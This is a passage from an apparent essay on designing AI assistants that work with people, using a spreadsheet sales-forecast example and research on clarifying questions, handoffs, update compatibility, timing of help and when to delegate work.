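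The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over all T rounds. With α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the researchers give efficient learning methods whose regret grows more slowly than T. Over enough rounds, the two therefore earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game of this kind, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong.

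The general method's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal through their actions which policy the assistant should follow, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

In the proof, the person rarely changes her policy while the assistant adapts quickly. That is a reasonable approach for designers to follow, but the theory is still far from practical for office work. The method requires the person to work out the best joint plan, which no analyst will do, and an assistant may wait a year to learn whether a forecast was any good. The guarantees also assume that nothing the assistant does affects what the person wants later, but an analyst often finds out what she wants by looking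 at a draft.

A person can sometimes reveal her goal much faster. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a single action is enough, provided that the person chooses it partly to show her goal and the assistant interprets it that way. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. The analyst could similarly fill in April and October for the new shop by hand, which would show the seasonal pattern without any explanation.

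For conversations, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply by its effect on later turns. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

S − min(λN, 1) + Q

S measures how well the final result meets the user's goal. N is the conversation's length in tokens, λ sets the penalty for length, and Q is a language model's score for how engaging the conversation was. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and the computation required. On simulated tasks in writing, coding and math, a small Llama model trained this way did 18.5% better on average than the best untrained version. This gain is relative to a low baseline, and accuracy in math rose only from 12.5% to 16.5%.

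The researchers then had 201 people recruited online write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. They also spent 15.6% less time than with a version that had only been told to be proactive, which often asked unnecessary questions. The writers rated their own documents, and everyone had to complete at least eight turns. The study is good evidence that CollabLLM was more pleasant and quicker to work with, but weaker evidence that it improved the writing.

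The method also has the weaknesses of simulated users, because work of this kind consistently relies on language models to play the user, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes.

### Leave work in a state that the person can continue

Once the assistant knows about the season, it could type £300,000 into the shop's row, or it could put the opening month in a labeled cell and the seasonal pattern in its own row, then calculate the shop's sales from these. Both versions correctly give £9.1 million. If the builders then postpone the opening to September, the analyst only has to change one cell in the second version, whereas in the first she has to work out where the £300,000 came from.

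A designer can train and test for handoff robustness by interrupting the assistant. Tandem training suggests that a model can learn this skill with little loss in its solo score, although its partners were other models. To test an office assistant, a designer could stop it at random points, give the unfinished file to someone with the analyst's skills, and measure how well and how quickly she finishes it. The test should also have her revise the file after an assumption changes, because a file that is easy to complete can still be hard to revise.

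Making an AI system's output easy for people to edit takes extra work and can rule out the most accurate method. For example, a statistical model might predict sales more accurately than any spreadsheet an analyst could edit. If she will revise the forecast every week, the spreadsheet may still give her better forecasts over the year, because she can adjust it when something happens that isn't in the past data. The statistical model is the better choice if nobody will revise the forecast.

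The file also has to suit the person who will take it over. A data scientist might prefer a short program to a spreadsheet with forty labeled cells. Similarly, the senior models that learned to write in their partner's German became less useful to an English speaker.

### Make errors predictable, and keep them so across updates

The analyst has learned that the assistant's formulas are reliable and that its estimates for shops with no sales history are poor, so she checks only the estimates. An update that improves the estimates but occasionally breaks a formula could make her forecasts worse, just as a more accurate adviser lowered people's results in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

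Before a release, a developer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the mistakes that only the new version makes. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930 right, but 40 of its 70 mistakes are on cases the old one got right. The AI's score when working alone rises by three percentage points, but the user needs to know about the 40 new mistakes, especially if they fall in a group of cases she has stopped checking. If the developer can't remove them, it can describe them in terms she would recognize, such as "formulas that refer to another sheet", and let her keep the old version until she finishes her forecast.

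Holding back an update denies people its improvements, and the old mistakes are still undesirable even when users know about them. Occasional users have little to lose when the errors change because they never learned the old pattern, so the more accurate version probably serves them better.

### Ask when information is missing, and keep earlier constraints

People leave things out when they talk to an assistant, as the vague first messages in ChatBench showed. The assistant can guess or ask. Let p be the chance that its guess is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time it takes the person to answer. Asking is worthwhile if

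p × L > c

If there is an even chance that the assistant has the seasonal pattern wrong, and correcting the forecast later would take 40 minutes, the expected loss is 20 minutes. The assistant should therefore ask about the pattern if the question takes one minute to answer. If it is equally unsure about the color of a chart, which takes 30 seconds to change, it should pick one and carry on.

These situations are hard for models to tell apart. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions that other researchers had labeled as ambiguous or clear. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

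| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Original Llama model | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

The training made the model ask clarifying questions more than three times as often when requests were ambiguous and almost three times as often when they were clear. If one request in ten is ambiguous, this adds about 37 useful questions and 163 needless ones per 1,000 requests. Each useful question then has to save the user about five and a half times the effort of answering a question, or the added questions take more effort than they save. If half of the requests are ambiguous, it has to save only one and a half times that effort. Designers therefore need to know how often users' requests are ambiguous before deciding how readily the assistant should ask.

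Some people who used CollabLLM complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given. The agents in RealCLI also broke nearly half of the constraints set early in the conversation, so designers shouldn't rely on the conversation history to enforce constraints. The assistant can keep a short list of constraints that the analyst can see and edit, and software can check each new version of the file against it. In the forecast, that means locking the northern cells and confirming after every change that they still add up to £4 million.

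Locking a cell doesn't resolve a conflict between instructions. If the analyst later asks for 2% off every region because of a price cut, she may have forgotten the bank's constraint on the north, or she may have cleared the change with the bank. The assistant should change the south, leave the north as it is, and ask her whether the constraint still applies. The list also needs a way to remove entries, because a constraint nobody has reviewed for six months can do as much harm as one the assistant forgot.

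### Fit initiative to the person

An assistant can give correct help at the wrong moment. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that follow people's daily activities in real time, distinguishes poor control over when to intervene from misreading the situation or failing to complete the task. The designer has to decide who initiates help and what should trigger it.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of starting AI help. Its 66 participants worked on puzzles in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let a red car out. Each puzzle had a $3 budget that fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made. A third of the participants could call the AI with a button. Another third set a timer in advance, so that the AI stepped in after, say, ten seconds without a move. The rest had no help. The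 AI always had the shortest solution from the current position, so the first two groups differed only in how help started.

People got equally far with the button and the timer, and neither group got further than those without help. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the button, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). It became significant after adjusting for how much help people had used (p = 0.028) or how far they had got (p = 0.039), but these adjusted results need caution because the timer itself could have affected both. With 22 people in each group, the study shows that users accept help after a pause, but it is only weak evidence that they prefer it.

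The behavior of people with the button is more useful to a designer. They typically paused longer before asking for help than before about 92% of their other actions in the same puzzle. A pause that is unusually long for a particular person may therefore be a good sign that they are stuck. Among people without help, ten of the 12 who planned their moves said they would prefer to ask for it, while five of the nine who used trial and error said they would prefer to get it after failed attempts.

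Pauses are harder to interpret in an office than in the puzzles. Every idle second in the puzzles cost money, so a person who stopped was probably thinking, but the analyst may be on the phone. If the assistant notices that the new shop's staff costs still start in January, it can put a note beside that row at once, because she can ignore it. It should wait for a pause before proposing a change, and interrupt her only if she is about to send the forecast to the bank. Adjusting these settings would take her some time, and many people will never change them, so the defaults matter a lot.

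Even timely help can confuse the person receiving it. Several participants couldn't understand why the AI had made its moves, and one asked for a commentary "so you can pick up where it left off".

### Leave the person a meaningful part

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI agent share a score and each steer a marker to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. One agent planned the best route for itself and ignored the person. Another, called Omit, planned the same way but left out any target the person was already heading for. Three more agents each added one rule to Omit: stay in the other half of the field, wait before choosing a new target, or take the least valuable targets first. Each person played with two of the agents and picked a favorite, then did so again with a different number of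 targets.

People chose Omit 65% of the time when targets were scarce and 62% when they were plentiful, compared with 20% and 23% for the inconsiderate agent, which ignored the person it worked with. Teams with Omit scored about as many points as teams with the inconsiderate agent, slightly fewer when targets were scarce and slightly more when they were plentiful. So a small change in what the agent took into account made it much more popular while barely changing the team's score.

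Objective measures from the game predicted only 62% of people's choices, when guessing would get about half right. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took targets they were pursuing. Their ratings of the agents predicted 81 to 84% of choices, but this comparison overstates the ratings' advantage, because someone who has just agreed that "the bot and I were a team" has nearly stated her choice already. The stakes were also low, since participants received $5 for a 25-minute session. People whose bonus depends on the result might tolerate a less considerate agent.

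Giving a person a larger part in a task doesn't always make that part more meaningful. When targets were scarce, people preferred the agent that took the least valuable ones, because it left the valuable ones to them. When targets were plentiful, this no longer helped them much, and they rated that agent as less competent than the others.

How a person and an AI divide the work can also affect its quality. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements with and without a language model, then ran the ads on social media and counted the clicks. Using the model as a ghostwriter to produce the main text brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. When the model instead gave feedback on people's own drafts, the non-experts' ads improved and became closer in content to the experts'. The researchers attribute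 the harm from ghostwriting to anchoring, or staying too close to the first version one sees.

The models in that experiment are several generations old, and experts might do well to stay close to a first draft from a current one. Anchoring is still a danger when the person knows something the model doesn't. The analyst has visited the new shop and seen that roadworks will block its entrance until August. If the assistant first suggests that the shop will reach 80% of normal sales in July, she may settle for 75%. It would be better to ask for her estimate first, then show her how other new shops did in their first months and let her revise it. This takes longer than accepting a suggested number, so the assistant should do it only for the few assumptions she knows most about, and handle routine work such as formatting dates itself.

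### Where the principles conflict

An assistant may need to ask a question when the person is busy. If the forecasting assistant waits to ask the analyst about the season, it may spend that time on the wrong forecast. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem for a helper that watches a person build something and has to infer which blocks she wants. The helper can't help much if it decides late, but it loses a lot of time if it decides early and picks the wrong goal. One way around this is to start with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The Minecraft assistant could dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, and leave the details until it had seen more. Similarly, the forecasting assistant can hold its question until the analyst pauses, and meanwhile build the cell for the opening month and the formulas that depend on it, which she will need whatever the seasonal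 pattern is.

An assistant that keeps adjusting to its user also becomes harder to predict. The results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one side should stay stable while the other adapts, and in their theory the assistant is the one that adapts. But users adapt too, and they can't learn the habits of an assistant that changes every day. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to adapt freely to changes in the task, such as a new opening date, and to change how it works only when the user asks.

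The hardest conflict is between getting the best joint result and giving the person a meaningful part in the work. When targets were scarce, the agent people liked least had the highest average team score, but only by a little. If the difference is that small, the designer should choose the agent people will want to keep using. If it is large, somebody has to decide how much the person's involvement is worth, which can't be determined from a benchmark or a satisfaction survey.

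### When to delegate the whole task

Sometimes the best results come from leaving the person out. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI led to losses on decisions where the AI was more accurate, so a designer shouldn't add human review to such a task without evidence that it helps.

Suppose the furniture company also needs a weekly forecast for each of its 3,000 products, to decide how much stock to send each shop. Nobody has time to consider 3,000 numbers properly. The goal is easy to state in advance, mistakes show up within days, and most cost little to correct. The company can compare the accuracy of the system's past forecasts with that of the analyst's adjusted versions. If her adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average, the company should stop asking her to adjust them.

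The annual forecast is different because the analyst has to defend it to the bank, revise it when plans change and add facts that aren't in any database. Even if the assistant's first version were more accurate than hers, she would still need to understand it well enough to do those things.

The company should also check whether her adjustments helped on some products and hurt on others, since the average can hide both. She may have been wrong to adjust the forecast for chairs but right to adjust the one for parasols, because she knew a large hotel was about to order some. The system can then forecast demand for chairs without her input, and the designer can give her a simple way to enter the hotel's order without reviewing the other 2,999 products.
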